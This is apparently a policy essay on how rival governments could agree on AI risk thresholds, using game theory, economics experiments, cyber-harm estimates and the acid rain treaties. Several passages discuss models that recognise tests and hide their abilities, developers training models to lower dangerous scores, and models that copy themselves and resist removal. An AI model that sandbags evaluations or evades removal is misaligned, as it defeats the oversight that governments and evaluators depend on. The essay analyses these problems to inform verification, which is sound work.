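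How precisely governments must know a threshold depends on the size of the loss, so this result is not a general rule that they must know it to within about 10%. The dividing line is the loss divided by the net cost of one more chip. If the loss had been 150 euros instead of 15, the line would have been at 158 chips, and even the range from 100 to 200 would have fallen on the cooperative side. In theory, a large enough disaster should deter governments that have only a vague idea where it begins, but they must also believe that the disaster is real. If the students facing a 150-euro loss had thought there was only a one in ten chance that any threshold existed, the expected loss would have been 15 euros again, and the line would have been back at 15.8. This matters for AI because experts disagree about whether some of the worst dangers exist at all.

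The students in these experiments also made a single decision, whereas governments learn about a danger over time. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people played over ten rounds in groups of six. Players who missed the threshold lost 90% of their remaining money. Most groups initially knew only that the threshold lay between 0 and 240 dollars, and some of them received a surprise warning halfway through that narrowed the range.

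| Information about the threshold | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|
| Known from the start (120 dollars) | 90% |
| 0–240 dollars, no warning | 42% |
| Warning: 84–156 dollars | 38% |
| Warning: 108–132 dollars | 61% |

The vague warning had no effect on contributions. Contributions were higher with the precise warning, but with only ten groups in each version, the rise from 42% to 61% could be due to chance. Hurlstone and colleagues also found that only two of the ten groups with the precise warning paid the 132 dollars that would have made them completely safe. Paying that amount would have cost each player 22 dollars, only 2 more than covering the middle of the range.

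*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2026) describes a more recent experiment that raised the cost of safety. It recruited 750 people online and put them in groups of five. When players knew the threshold, all 25 groups reached it if it required half of their money, but only 64% did if it required three-quarters. Other groups at first expected the threshold to fall within a wide range around the lower amount, then learned halfway through that it was close to the higher one. Even when this warning was precise, only 36% of them contributed enough, which was not reliably more than the 28% of groups that had faced a wide range around the higher amount from the start.

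So knowing the threshold may not be enough when staying safe is expensive. A's situation is closer to the expensive version of the experiment, because A would have to give up its best product. The experiments also gave everyone the same costs, which made an equal share the natural pledge. In the 2012 version with full information, 56% of students bought exactly 15 chips, the equal share. A and B have no equal share to pledge, because a limit costs A much more than B.

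Uncertainty about a threshold does harm in some experiments but not in others. *One bad apple spoils the barrel* reports that it made no difference to contributions when they were added together, but was particularly harmful when the smallest contribution decided the outcome. Limits on AI resemble the second case, since one country's release of a dangerous model can undo everyone else's restraint. In *Threshold ambiguity and sustainable resource management*, people sharing a resource cooperated about equally well whether they knew a range for the threshold or only that a threshold existed. Rough estimates of where AI becomes dangerous may therefore do little to improve cooperation.

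### AI may have no cliff to find

The mechanism depends on harm jumping suddenly at some point. For cyberattacks, damage more likely rises gradually as models improve. The two invented experts disagreed widely about how much damage a 40% model would add, but neither expected a jump at 41%.

Some other dangers might have a cliff. A model that can copy itself onto other computers and resist removal could be one, because its escape might be irreversible. But a test score wouldn't show where the cliff is. If a model completes 40% of a set of self-copying exercises, the danger could begin at 45%, at 90% or not at all. Even if A and B measured the score to within a single point, they would need evidence connecting scores to real harm to locate the cliff, and there is none for a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

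Governments can declare a threshold without doing enough to stay below it. In 2009, the Copenhagen Accord presented 2°C as the scientific view of how much warming the world should allow, but Barrett and Dannenberg point out that the pledges countries then made virtually guaranteed that warming would exceed it. If A and B declared 60% to be dangerous, A would face no consequence at 61% unless B imposed one.

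### Catching a breach

B can punish only what it notices. In the yearly game, A keeps to the limit when its weight on next year, *w*, is at least 1/(1 + 2*q*), where *q* is the chance that B notices a breach in a given year and then stops complying for good. (The condition is the same whether A plans to breach once or to carry on until B catches it.)

A shared test could make it easier to notice breaches by raising *q*. It could also prevent false alarms, in which B accuses A even though A has complied. Let *f* be the yearly chance of a false alarm, and suppose that B responds to one exactly as it would to a real breach. While the agreement lasts, A gets 2 more per year than it would without it, and the agreement survives each year with probability 1 − *f*. Its total value to A is therefore 2/(1 − *w*(1 − *f*)). A breach gains A 1 now but raises the chance of losing the agreement from *f*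 to *q*. A complies when

*w*(*q* − *f*) × 2/(1 − *w*(1 − *f*)) ≥ 1, which gives *w* ≥ 1/(1 + 2*q* − 3*f*)

| Chance that B notices a breach | Smallest *w* with no false alarms | Smallest *w* with a 5% chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 25% | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 0.95 |

With these payoffs, lowering the false alarm rate by one percentage point does as much good as raising the detection rate by one and a half points. A has less reason to protect the agreement if it will probably collapse over a false accusation anyway.

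Tests can easily produce false alarms. Suppose A's model can solve 38% of all hacking exercises of a certain kind, below a 40% limit. On a random sample of 100 exercises, it will score above 40% about 30% of the time by chance. On a sample of 1,000, it will do so about 9% of the time. If A and B also use different tests, they can sincerely disagree about whether A has breached the limit. A shared test with enough exercises would prevent most of these disputes.

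*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a test using the exercise that AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview, a 32-step takeover of a simulated corporate network. Each model would get 100 million tokens per attempt and a number of attempts fixed in advance. A model would need extra safeguards if its rate of complete takeovers was distinguishable from zero. The test should rarely raise a false alarm, because a model that lacks the skill to complete all 32 steps is very unlikely to do so by luck.

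Missed breaches are the bigger problem for this test. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all ten of ten attempts about 60% of the time, so the chance of catching it is only 40%. With 50 attempts, the chance rises to 92%. In the game above, this would lower the smallest sufficient *w* from 0.56 to 0.35. (The proposal also looks at the lower end of a confidence interval, so that the result doesn't depend on a single noisy attempt. But by the formula it uses, one success in ten is enough to put the lower end above zero, so this precaution has no effect.)

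### Inspectors need access

These figures assume that B can test every model A builds, and a better test helps much less without that access. If B can examine only one model in ten, even a perfect test can catch at most 10% of breaches. Moving from ten attempts to 50 would then raise the overall chance of detection from 4% to 9%, and *w* would still have to be at least 0.84.

B can test a model that A's developers sell to the public, as long as A lets B's citizens use it. A could block that access, as the US government did in June 2026 when it suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. For a model that a company uses only internally, B needs A's permission. A may refuse even if it isn't cheating, because a thorough test would show a rival exactly what A's best model can do. Even with access, B may not get accurate results, because the model could recognise the test and hide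 its abilities.

Checking some limits also requires access to much more than the model. Suppose a limit allows a dangerous model as long as only vetted customers can use it. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, inspectors would need to know how often impostors pass the identity checks, how often users get around the monitoring, and how well the company protects the model from theft. The paper describes its proposed limit on hacking ability as verifiable but not yet enforceable, because no existing body can compel such audits across companies. California's SB 53, for example, penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for missing a shared minimum. If no one can yet compel these audits within one country, rival governments are unlikely to let each other conduct them soon.

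### Putting rival limits into one unit

A and B wrote their limits as percentages on the same test, so they could at least see that 50% is looser than 30%. Companies' limits are much harder to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives the wording three of them use, in versions from April 2025 to April 2026. Where a company has two levels for either of the first two dangers, the table paraphrases the lower one.

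| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | The model removes bottlenecks to attacks on a larger scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets |
| Biological weapons | The model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |
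| Automated AI research | AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Using the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | A new generation of models takes one-fifth as long as in 2024, sustained for several months |

Google DeepMind defines its cyber limit by harm, and OpenAI defines its limit by what the model can do, so a model could cross one limit without crossing the other. Anthropic's older policy described dangerous cyber capabilities but left the limit undecided, and the February 2026 version dropped the category.

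These differences had practical effects in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the network takeover in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI placed the model at its "High" level, added safeguards and set up a programme for trusted users. Claude Mythos Preview completed the takeover in 6 of 10 attempts in AISI's more recent evaluation, up from the 3 of 10 first reported, but no threshold in Anthropic's policy applied to this result. A company can still act without a threshold, but outsiders can't check whether it did what it had promised. Under the proposed common limit, both models would have triggered extra safeguards.

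### What the cyber calculation shows

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compares limits on cyberattacks by converting them into expected harm in dollars per year. For each of ten kinds of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, as Murray and colleagues do. For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, it assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI. A model like Mythos Preview would add 10%, or 5,000 attempts. Each would have a 60% chance of success, taken directly from the 6 takeovers in 10 attempts, and each success would cost 4 million dollars. The added harm comes to 12 billion dollars a year. Across all ten kinds of attack, the total is 67.9 billion dollars if the model is available to the public through an ordinary online service.

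The same calculation gives very different results for other kinds of access. The right-hand column shows how those results change if cybercrime without AI costs $100 billion or $1 trillion a year instead of the central estimate of $500 billion.

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year (billions of dollars) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | 135.8 | 27.2–271.6 |
| Public online service | 67.9 | 13.6–135.8 |
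| Public service with safety filters | 39.3 | 7.9–78.7 |
| Vetted customers | 0.32 | 0.06–0.63 |
| Company staff | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 |

This could help A and B negotiate, because it gives them more to offer each other. A could offer to restrict its strongest model to vetted customers in exchange for a higher score limit. They might find a deal that both prefer to splitting the difference at 40%.

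The figures are much weaker than the idea. The paper presents them as illustrations and draws only one firm conclusion, that public access to such a model adds more than $1 billion of harm a year. It uses a $1 billion threshold because California's law defines a catastrophe by that figure. However, the law's figure refers to damage from a single incident, while the paper's is the total harm from a year of mostly small crimes.

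The calculation's assumptions could make its total too high or too low. The calculation leaves out any help AI gives defenders. If that help cancelled out all the added harm from phishing, email fraud and other low-skilled attacks, the total would fall to about 18 billion. But the calculation also counts only additional attacks and assumes that existing criminals get no better. If their 50,000 attempts on large companies also succeeded 60% of the time instead of the assumed 50%, that improvement alone would add 20 billion.

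The result for vetted customers is especially fragile. It depends on the assumption that vetting cuts harm from the least skilled criminals to 0.1% of what public access would allow, and that figure isn't based on any measurement. If the true figure were 5%, the added harm would be about $1.6 billion instead of $0.32 billion, and the model would exceed the limit.

The calculation also fits poorly with the proposed limit. A model that never completes the network takeover would still add 49.9 billion dollars of harm a year, mainly by helping with fraud and phishing. GPT-5.5 would add 55.9 billion and Mythos Preview 67.9 billion. By this estimate, harm doesn't jump sharply when models start completing takeovers, and a government worried about 1 billion dollars of harm should have acted long before then. The paper's defence is that the first successful takeovers mark a real change in what models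 can do, whatever the dollar figures. That is a reasonable argument for looking harder at such models, but it doesn't depend on converting anything into a common unit.

### Why biology has no number yet

The three companies' wording is most similar for biological weapons, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* could not derive a numerical limit for them. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that researchers have almost nothing to check their assumptions against, whereas cyber researchers have many recorded attacks.

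The paper divides an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiplies the chances of success at each stage to get the overall chance. If attackers already have a 50% chance of succeeding at planning, a perfect AI adviser can at most double their overall chance by helping with that stage. If a later stage that needs hands-on laboratory skill has a 1% chance of success, raising it to 10% makes the whole attack ten times as likely to succeed. Existing tests mostly cover planning and other tasks that depend on information, and provide much less evidence about the stages where attackers are currently most likely to fail.

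Anthropic has run trials that cover more of the process. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of the company's warning level of 2. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. But the trials were small, other organisations can't repeat them, and the differences between the models may be noise.

The paper therefore describes what a limit might look like once better evidence exists. It would apply when experts' estimates imply that, in the most severe 10% of simulated scenarios, a model multiplies the chance of a successful attack by some agreed factor, such as two, and that the gains come from the stages that are now hardest. Governments that want a common biological limit could pay for those estimates now.

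### A speed limit for AI research

Automated AI research has no obvious unit of harm, so *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compares the companies' limits by speed. Anthropic's limit is a doubling of the rate of AI progress. Over a year, that gives two years' worth of progress, one year more than usual. OpenAI's limit is five times the usual speed for several months. If "several" means three, that gives 15 months' worth of progress in 3 months, which is also one year more than usual. Google DeepMind's limit uses the word "substantially", which is vague enough to fit either.

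The proposed common limit is progress at five times the past trend for at least three months. The paper measures progress with an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, 134 days later. Scores rose by about 43.6 points per year over that period, compared with 16.4 for earlier Claude models. This is about 2.7 times as fast, well below the proposed limit of five.

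But 2.7 is more than double, and if Anthropic's models kept improving at that rate, they would gain an extra year of progress in a little over seven months. That could cross Anthropic's own limit, if automation was plausibly the cause, but it would never cross the common one. The two limits match only at the speeds and durations the companies specify. Where they differ, the paper uses the looser one so that every company can accept it.

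A limit of this kind also takes effect late, because faster progress can be measured only after it has produced new models. A company could delay a release to keep the measured rate down, so inspectors would need to see models before release.

### The same unit doesn't settle the limit

Suppose a translation that both governments trust shows that A's limit allows 100 million dollars of added harm a year and B's allows 50 million. They now know they disagree about how much harm to accept, not just about how to predict it. They can stop commissioning studies that won't change either government's mind, and they can see how large a concession each would have to make.

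But they still have to choose a figure. Taking the looser limit, as the paper does for AI research, would give A everything it wants, and taking the stricter one would do the same for B, so they would have to bargain over who gives way.

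## How shared measurements could expose or deepen disagreement

A and B may find it easier to accept a limit when neither knows which of them will have to hold back a model. Suppose a limit would prevent harm worth 6 to each country, but the country that has to hold back a model would lose 8. Each government thinks its own developers are as likely as the other's to build that model. Each therefore expects a net gain of 6 − 8/2 = 2, and both accept the limit.

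Then they run a shared test, which shows that A's best model is over the limit and B's is not. A would now get 6 − 8 = −2 from the limit, so it refuses to sign, while B would get 6. The two countries together would still gain 4, so B can restore the deal by paying A between 2 and 6. A payment of 4 leaves each country with 2, which is what both expected before the test.

Economists call the ignorance that made the first deal possible a "veil of uncertainty". According to Kolstad (2005), in *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements*, the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan developed the idea to explain how people could agree on a constitution. A dairy farmer may fight a cut in milk price supports but back a general rule against political interference in prices, because the general rule's effect on the farm is much harder to predict. The political scientist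 Oran Young applied their idea to treaties in *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), when he asked why states agree on joint rules for some cross-border problems but not others.

Kolstad also cites the economist Richard Cooper, who studied a century of public health agreements and concluded that countries were unlikely to cooperate systematically while cooperation had a cost and its benefits were uncertain. This is the opposite of Young's conclusion, but the two are compatible because Young meant ignorance about who will win and lose, and Cooper meant ignorance about whether cooperation is worth it at all. A shared test could reduce both kinds of ignorance.

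### Was there an agreement to lose?

In the example, the test creates a disagreement. Both governments would have signed the day before, when they were unsure only about whose model would exceed the limit.

But this can happen only if each side is fairly unsure whether it will have to hold back a model. If A puts its chance of having to do so at *p*, it expects 6 − 8*p* from the limit, and B expects 6 − 8(1 − *p*). Both accept only if *p* is between 25% and 75%. A's developers are ahead, so A might put its chance at 90%. It would then expect −1.2 and refuse before anyone had run the test. The result would only expose a conflict that already existed. That could be useful if B had thought A was refusing because it didn't care about the danger, since B could now offer to share A's loss.

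A and B may also appear to agree when they don't. Suppose both sign a ban on models "capable of serious cyberattacks", which A takes to mean a score above 60% and B a score above 30%. Once A's model scores 45% on a shared test, they will argue about whether A has broken the ban. They would have done better to discover this difference before signing.

Signing before the test doesn't remove A's problem either. After the result, A still gets −2 a year by complying, and it can leave. However, a test shows only who is ahead now. Suppose these payoffs recur every year, one country at a time has to hold back, and the leader keeps its lead into the next year with probability *k*. As before, *w* is the weight on next year's payoff. If *L* is the value of the agreement to the leader and *F* its value to the follower, then

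*L* = −2 + *w*[*kL* + (1 − *k*)*F*]

*F* = 6 + *w*[*kF* + (1 − *k*)*L*]

Solving these shows that *L* is at least zero when *w* ≥ 1/(3 − 2*k*). If the lead has an even chance of changing hands each year, A will sign even after seeing the result, provided *w* is at least 50%. If A has a 90% chance of keeping its lead each year, *w* has to be at least 83%. If A expects to lead forever, it will never sign without a payment. The same condition determines whether A stays in the agreement later, assuming the agreement would end if A left. A long-lasting limit can therefore bring back some of the veil, although in Fearon's model it would also make both sides bargain harder over the terms.

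### Learning before signing a treaty

Economists have studied this question mostly through environmental treaties. Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, argued that countries are more likely to form a coalition when they are similar, and that they look more similar before they learn how a problem will affect each of them. Better scientific information could therefore leave the world worse off by making a coalition less likely.

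Their model has three countries that can each cut pollution. Every country benefits from each cut, but only the country making the cut pays for it. They all have the same costs and differ only in how much they benefit. A 2010 paper by Finus and Pintassilgo, also called *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, extended the model to any number of countries.

In their version with three countries, each unit of total cuts is worth 1 to one country, 2 to another and 3 to the third. A country's own cuts cost it half their square, so a cut of 6 costs 18. Countries that sign the treaty choose the cuts that give them the highest joint payoff, which means 6 each if all three sign. A country that stays out does whatever suits it best and still benefits from the others' cuts. Their formulas give these payoffs:

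| Benefit per unit of cuts | Payoff if all three sign | Payoff if this country stays out and the other two sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 36 | 22.5 |

Before they learn who benefits most, each country expects a benefit of 2 per unit. It gets 18 whether it signs or stays out, and the model assumes that a country facing a tie will sign. All three therefore join, for a total payoff of 54. Once they know their positions, the country with the lowest benefit leaves. The middle country would get 9.5 from a treaty with the remaining one, but 10 if they all acted alone, so it leaves too. The total payoff falls to 29. (The original treaty was hardly robust, since it depended on how countries break a tie.)

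Payments between countries reverse the result. The country with the highest benefit gains 13.5 by keeping the treaty together, and the country with the lowest needs 10.5 to stay. The first can pay the second any amount between these, which leaves up to 3 units to give the middle country a reason to stay as well. Before the countries learned their positions, nothing was left over. Differences between countries can therefore make a treaty more stable, provided that those who gain most pay those who gain least.

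Learning also helps when countries know they will all benefit equally but don't know by how much. Suppose the benefit to each of the three is either 1 or 3. If they have to act without knowing which, each cuts 6 and expects a payoff of 18. If they learn first, each cuts 3 when the benefit is 1 and 9 when it is 3, and expects a payoff of 22.5. All three sign whether or not they learn first.

Finus and Pintassilgo's results for different numbers of countries depend on what the countries learn and whether they can pay each other:

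| What countries learn before signing | Payments allowed? | Effect compared with never learning |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits most | No | Fewer sign and the total payoff falls |
| Who benefits most | Yes | At least as many sign, and the total payoff rises if there are ten or more countries |
| How much everyone benefits | Makes no difference | As many sign and the total payoff rises |
| Who has the highest costs | No | Fewer sign, and the total payoff falls unless there are eight or more countries |
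| Who has the highest costs | Yes | As many sign and the total payoff rises |

### How much depends on the model

Other economists have found that learning can do harm even when it affects every country alike. *Uncertainty, Learning and International Environmental Agreements* (Ulph, Pintassilgo and Finus, 2018) describes a model by Charles Kolstad and Alistair Ulph in which each country either pollutes or stops completely. A country that pollutes gets a benefit of 1 and does damage *d* to every country. Members of a treaty stop polluting when their number times *d* is at least 1. The stable treaty is the smallest group that meets this condition, because if one member left, all the others would start polluting again.

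With 20 countries, ten sign the treaty if the damage *d* is 0.1, but only two if it is 0.5. Fewer sign when the danger is greater because a smaller group already has enough reason to act, and the rest can leave the work to it. If the two values are equally likely, countries that learn *d* first get an average total payoff of −86, compared with zero if nobody polluted. Countries that never learn it act on the average damage of 0.3. Four sign, and the expected total is −80, compared with −100 without any treaty. Kolstad and Ulph found that learning lowered the total payoff for most of the values they considered.

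That result assumes that governments care only about the average outcome. Ulph and colleagues show that when governments are strongly averse to risk, learning before signing gives the better result for most parameter values. They suggest this may help explain why it took so long to get from the Kyoto Protocol to the Paris Agreement, since cautious governments wanted to know more before committing.

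An agreement's stability also depends on how the other members respond when one leaves. *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements* (Fujita, 2005) uses a model with unrestricted payments between countries, in which this response matters much more than the timing of the research. If any departure ends the whole agreement, an agreement among all countries can be stable whether they negotiate before or after learning. If the others carry on without the country that left, an agreement among four or more countries fails even before they learn anything. *Uncertainty and climate treaties* (Dellink and Finus, 2012) also reaches much more positive conclusions about learning when it uses a richer climate model with varied regions and payments between them.

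Ignorance about who will gain can even block a good policy. In an earlier paper, Finus and Pintassilgo (2009), in *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning for the Success of International Climate Agreements*, cite work by the economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik on trade reform. As an invented example of their argument, suppose five countries vote on a rule that would give three of them 2 each and cost the other two 2 each. Two countries know they will gain. The other three know only that one of them will gain and two will lose, so each expects to lose two-thirds of a unit, and together they vote the rule down. If they had known their positions, the rule would have passed by three votes to two. (This depends on majority voting, and A and B each have a veto.)

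These results are all theoretical, and AI differs from pollution in important ways. A country can cut pollution a little, whereas releasing a model is closer to a yes-or-no choice. With only two countries that matter, there is no smaller treaty to fall back on. Still, Finus and Pintassilgo offer a rule of thumb that ignorance is more likely to help when countries are more uncertain about how the gains will be divided than about how large they are. For AI, the reverse seems true, because governments have a better idea of which country is ahead than of how serious the worst dangers are. Shared testing should therefore do more to help A and B judge whether a limit is worthwhile than to reveal which of them would lose more from it.

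The main obstacle is the need for payments. In Kolstad's model, two countries with equal costs and equal expected benefits don't need a payment to cooperate before they learn their true benefits. After they learn them, one country needs a payment in about 71% of cases by Kolstad's formula, because it would benefit little but still have to make the same cuts, mostly for the other's sake.

Kolstad uses the size of this payment to measure how hard it is to reach an agreement, because direct payments between governments are politically difficult. One of the US government's main objections to the Kyoto Protocol was that it provided for payments to Russia. Governments can sometimes disguise a payment as a concession on another subject. In negotiations with the United States over the Columbia River, Canada may have received a generous share of the gains in return for better defence support. A and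 B could also agree before the test that whichever country doesn't have to hold back a model will pay the other 4. Kolstad excludes promises that depend on a later result, on the grounds that governments are unlikely to make them.

### Lying about the cost

If B has to compensate A, both have a reason to lie. Suppose A claims that the limit costs it 11 instead of 8 and asks for at least 5, while B claims that the limit is worth only 3 and offers no more than that. They will not agree, even though any payment between 2 and 6 would leave both better off.

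*How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation* (Urpelainen, 2012) analyses a related lie. Some states are vulnerable, meaning that cooperating would leave them in a much weaker position if the agreement later broke down. A country that paused AI development might be vulnerable because its researchers could leave and its rivals could catch up. It would reasonably want compensation for taking that risk. But a state that isn't vulnerable gains by pretending to be, because the lie lets it avoid compensating a vulnerable partner or collect compensation from one that isn't. A forum where states can describe their situations doesn't help, because they can lie there without penalty.

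Worry about vulnerability affected the talks France and West Germany held between 1983 and 1985 about building a fighter aircraft together. The French feared that West German companies would learn how to make fighters and then compete with them in other markets, so France would not accept an equal partnership without a substantial payment. The two countries failed to agree. Urpelainen uses the case to illustrate the theory, not to test it.

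States can tell these lies without shared testing, and testing could make some of them harder to tell. If A's model scores only 20%, A can't easily claim that a 40% limit would force it to withdraw a valuable product. But a score of 45% doesn't show how much money A would lose or how quickly its rivals would catch up. To check those claims, B would need evidence about sales, costs and research plans, which A has good reasons to keep private. Urpelainen suggests that states could instead prove their vulnerability by doing something that only a vulnerable state would find easy, but doubts that such actions often exist. States more often settle for a shallower agreement, such as one that requires them to notify each other rather than stop.

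### Gaming the score

If a high score would force A to withdraw a model, A could try to avoid that through weak elicitation or by changing what counts as dangerous. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, warns that companies can manipulate thresholds that lack a clear justification. For example, a company might argue for raising the number of deaths that defines a catastrophe so that its own system falls into a lower risk class.

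One of Kasirzadeh's proposals is to make developers pay according to how accurately they classify their models. Suppose complying with the limit would cost a developer 8. If it hides a bad result, inspectors catch it with probability *q*, and it then has to comply and also pay a fine. Hiding the result stops being worthwhile when the fine is at least 8(1 − *q*)/*q*. The fine must therefore be at least 8 if inspectors catch half of all cases, 24 if they catch a quarter, and 72 if they catch one in ten. A government can impose such fines on its own developers, but B can't fine A, so A has to be deterred by the fear of losing the agreement.

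Developers can also change a model's score by training it for the test. If A's developer trains its model to refuse the 100 exercises in the shared test, the score might fall from 45% to 25% while the model's skill at breaking into other computers stays the same. Other test results make models look better than they are in real use, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (2026), a post on the OECD's AI policy site that cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers have a reason to raise scores when they want customers and to lower some scores when they face a limit on dangerous skills.

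The usual defence is to test the model again on new exercises. If it scores 25% on the old set and 45% on 100 new exercises of the same difficulty, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 200 times. A gap of 5 points could easily be chance. Evaluators therefore need a steady supply of secret exercises, and A and B have to agree on who writes them and agree that the new set is as hard as the old one.

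Some recent models make this problem worse because they can recognise a test. They may then behave better than usual or fail to show what they can do, even if no government or company wanted them to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have become better at telling tests apart from real use.

High and low scores don't lose their value equally when dangerous models hold back on a test. Suppose half the models that A and B test are dangerous, and the test gives a high score to 90% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones. Now suppose dangerous models recognise the test half the time and, when they do, always hold back enough to get a low score.

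| | If no model holds back | If dangerous models hold back half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a model with a high score is dangerous | 95% | 90% |
| Chance that a model with a low score is dangerous | 10% | 37% |

A high score is still good evidence that a model is capable, because a model can't easily complete a difficult attack by accident, but a low score becomes much weaker evidence that it is safe. So A and B could agree that a high score requires extra safeguards, but they would have less reason to agree that a low score permits release. Tests of how a model tends to behave are less reliable, because a model that recognises such a test only has to behave well until the test ends.

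Gaming creates new disagreements. A and B might both have believed the score before they attached a duty to it. Afterwards, B has reason to doubt every low score from A's developers, and A can dismiss B's doubts as an attempt to hold back a competitor. They could reduce the problem by basing duties on several kinds of evidence, such as new exercises, records of real misuse and inspections of the company, since these would be harder for a developer to manipulate all at once. But they would then have to agree on what to do when the evidence conflicts.

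### More testing instead of a decision

Technical cooperation could also become a substitute for agreeing on limits. A government that doesn't want a limit can fund more tests, send experts to meetings and point to progress without telling a developer to stop. It can also cite uncertainty as a reason not to act, as President George W. Bush did when he opposed the Kyoto Protocol in 2001. Finus and Pintassilgo note that one of the reasons he gave was the "incomplete state of scientific knowledge". More research can weaken this argument but can't remove it entirely, because there is always more to learn.

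The record on AI partly fits this worry. Since the Seoul summit, governments have made much more progress on testing than on thresholds. The US government, for example, has greatly expanded its testing without agreeing to any international limit on risk. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for the government to test frontier models. According to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, CAISI also has voluntary testing arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Google and Microsoft.

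However, testing delays a limit only if governments would have agreed on one sooner without it, and there is little sign that they would have. The Trump administration objects to slowing AI development mainly because it wants to stay ahead of China, and it would presumably still object if CAISI closed. Most of the people who run the tests also wouldn't be the ones negotiating a limit, so stopping their work would free up few diplomats.

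There is some evidence that testing can speed up decisions. The OECD post argues that better evaluation could lead to "swifter, more confident policy decisions", though it gives no case where this happened. The dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is better evidence, because CAISI's tests helped to end it. But that dispute ended with one government lifting its own restriction, which doesn't show that tests help rival governments agree to impose one.

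Waiting for better tests can be reasonable. In the earlier example, a limit costs 8 and is worth 6 to each of the two countries if the danger is real. If the probability of that is *r*, the expected gain to the two countries together is 12*r* − 8 a year, which is positive when *r* is above two-thirds. If *r* is 50%, they should wait for better evidence. If *r* is 90%, waiting a year forgoes an expected gain of 2.8, and it has no benefit if they can drop the limit as soon as a test shows there is no danger. But if a mistaken limit would make A permanently lose a lead worth 40, the 10% chance of that is an expected loss of 4, and waiting is better again. Postponing a limit therefore makes most sense when the present evidence is weak or the limit would be hard to undo.

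An outsider can't easily tell such caution from stalling, since both lead to more testing and no limit. One useful sign is whether a government will say in advance what result would change its mind, and when it expects to have that result.

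## What happened when other fields agreed measurements before limits

European governments set up shared monitoring of acid rain before they agreed to reduce it. American and Soviet scientists agreed on a way to detect nuclear tests years before their governments limited underground ones. Food regulators agreed that their standards should rest on sound science, then split almost evenly over hormones in beef. For each case, it helps to know what governments measured together, what limit some of them wanted, who would have paid for it, and whether the shared measurement made a deal easier.

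### Acid rain in Europe

Power stations that burn coal and oil release sulphur, which can drift across borders and fall as acid rain on another country's lakes and forests. In 1979, governments in Europe and North America signed a convention on the problem. It set no figures for cutting emissions, but it supported a joint programme, called EMEP, to monitor air pollutants in Europe and work out how far they travelled. The *Protocol dealing with Long-Term Financing* (1984) notes that EMEP had until then relied on money from the United Nations Environment Programme and voluntary contributions from governments. Governments could agree fairly easily to put the funding on a lasting basis in 1984, because monitoring stations cost far less than cleaning up power stations.

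A limit followed a year later, when governments concluded the United Nations' *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on long-range transboundary air pollution* (1987) in Helsinki in July 1985. It required each member to cut its sulphur emissions, or the amount that crossed its borders, by at least 30%. The United Kingdom, Poland and the United States, all major emitters, did not sign.

The 30% figure didn't come from the monitoring programme. No calculation showed that lakes needed a 30% cut, rather than 20% or 60%, to recover. A flat percentage also didn't account for how much a country had already cut, what further cuts would cost or where its sulphur landed.

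Before the next round of talks, scientists mapped critical loads for sulphur across Europe. *The use of critical loads in emission reduction agreements in Europe* defines a critical load as the largest deposit that doesn't increase the probability of damage to forest soils and surface waters. Researchers calculated these loads from national data where available and from a European database elsewhere. The most sensitive areas were mostly in northern and central Europe.

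An invented example shows what such maps add. Suppose a lake district can absorb 5 units of sulphur a year but receives 8. Countries U and V each emit 100 units, of which 6 of U's and 2 of V's land on the lakes. If both cut by the same percentage, each has to cut 37.5%, or 75 units in total. If U cuts 50% and V cuts nothing, the lakes also receive 3 fewer units, but the total cut is only 50. At the same cost per unit, the second plan is a third cheaper, but U pays for 50 units instead of 37.5 and V pays for none. A test can lift the veil of uncertainty in this way, because the data that reveal the cheaper agreement also show U that it would bear the whole cost.

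The protocol signed in Oslo in 1994 set a separate target for each country. Germany promised to cut emissions by 83% from 1980 levels by 2000, while Greece and Portugal promised no cut by that date. Britain, which had refused the flat 30%, accepted cuts of 50% by 2000 and 80% by 2010. Scientists' estimates of how far sulphur deposits exceeded critical loads were a starting point for the talks, but governments still had to decide how much of the excess to remove and by when. According to InforMEA, a United Nations treaty database, the parties recognised that they would not reach the critical loads in a single step.

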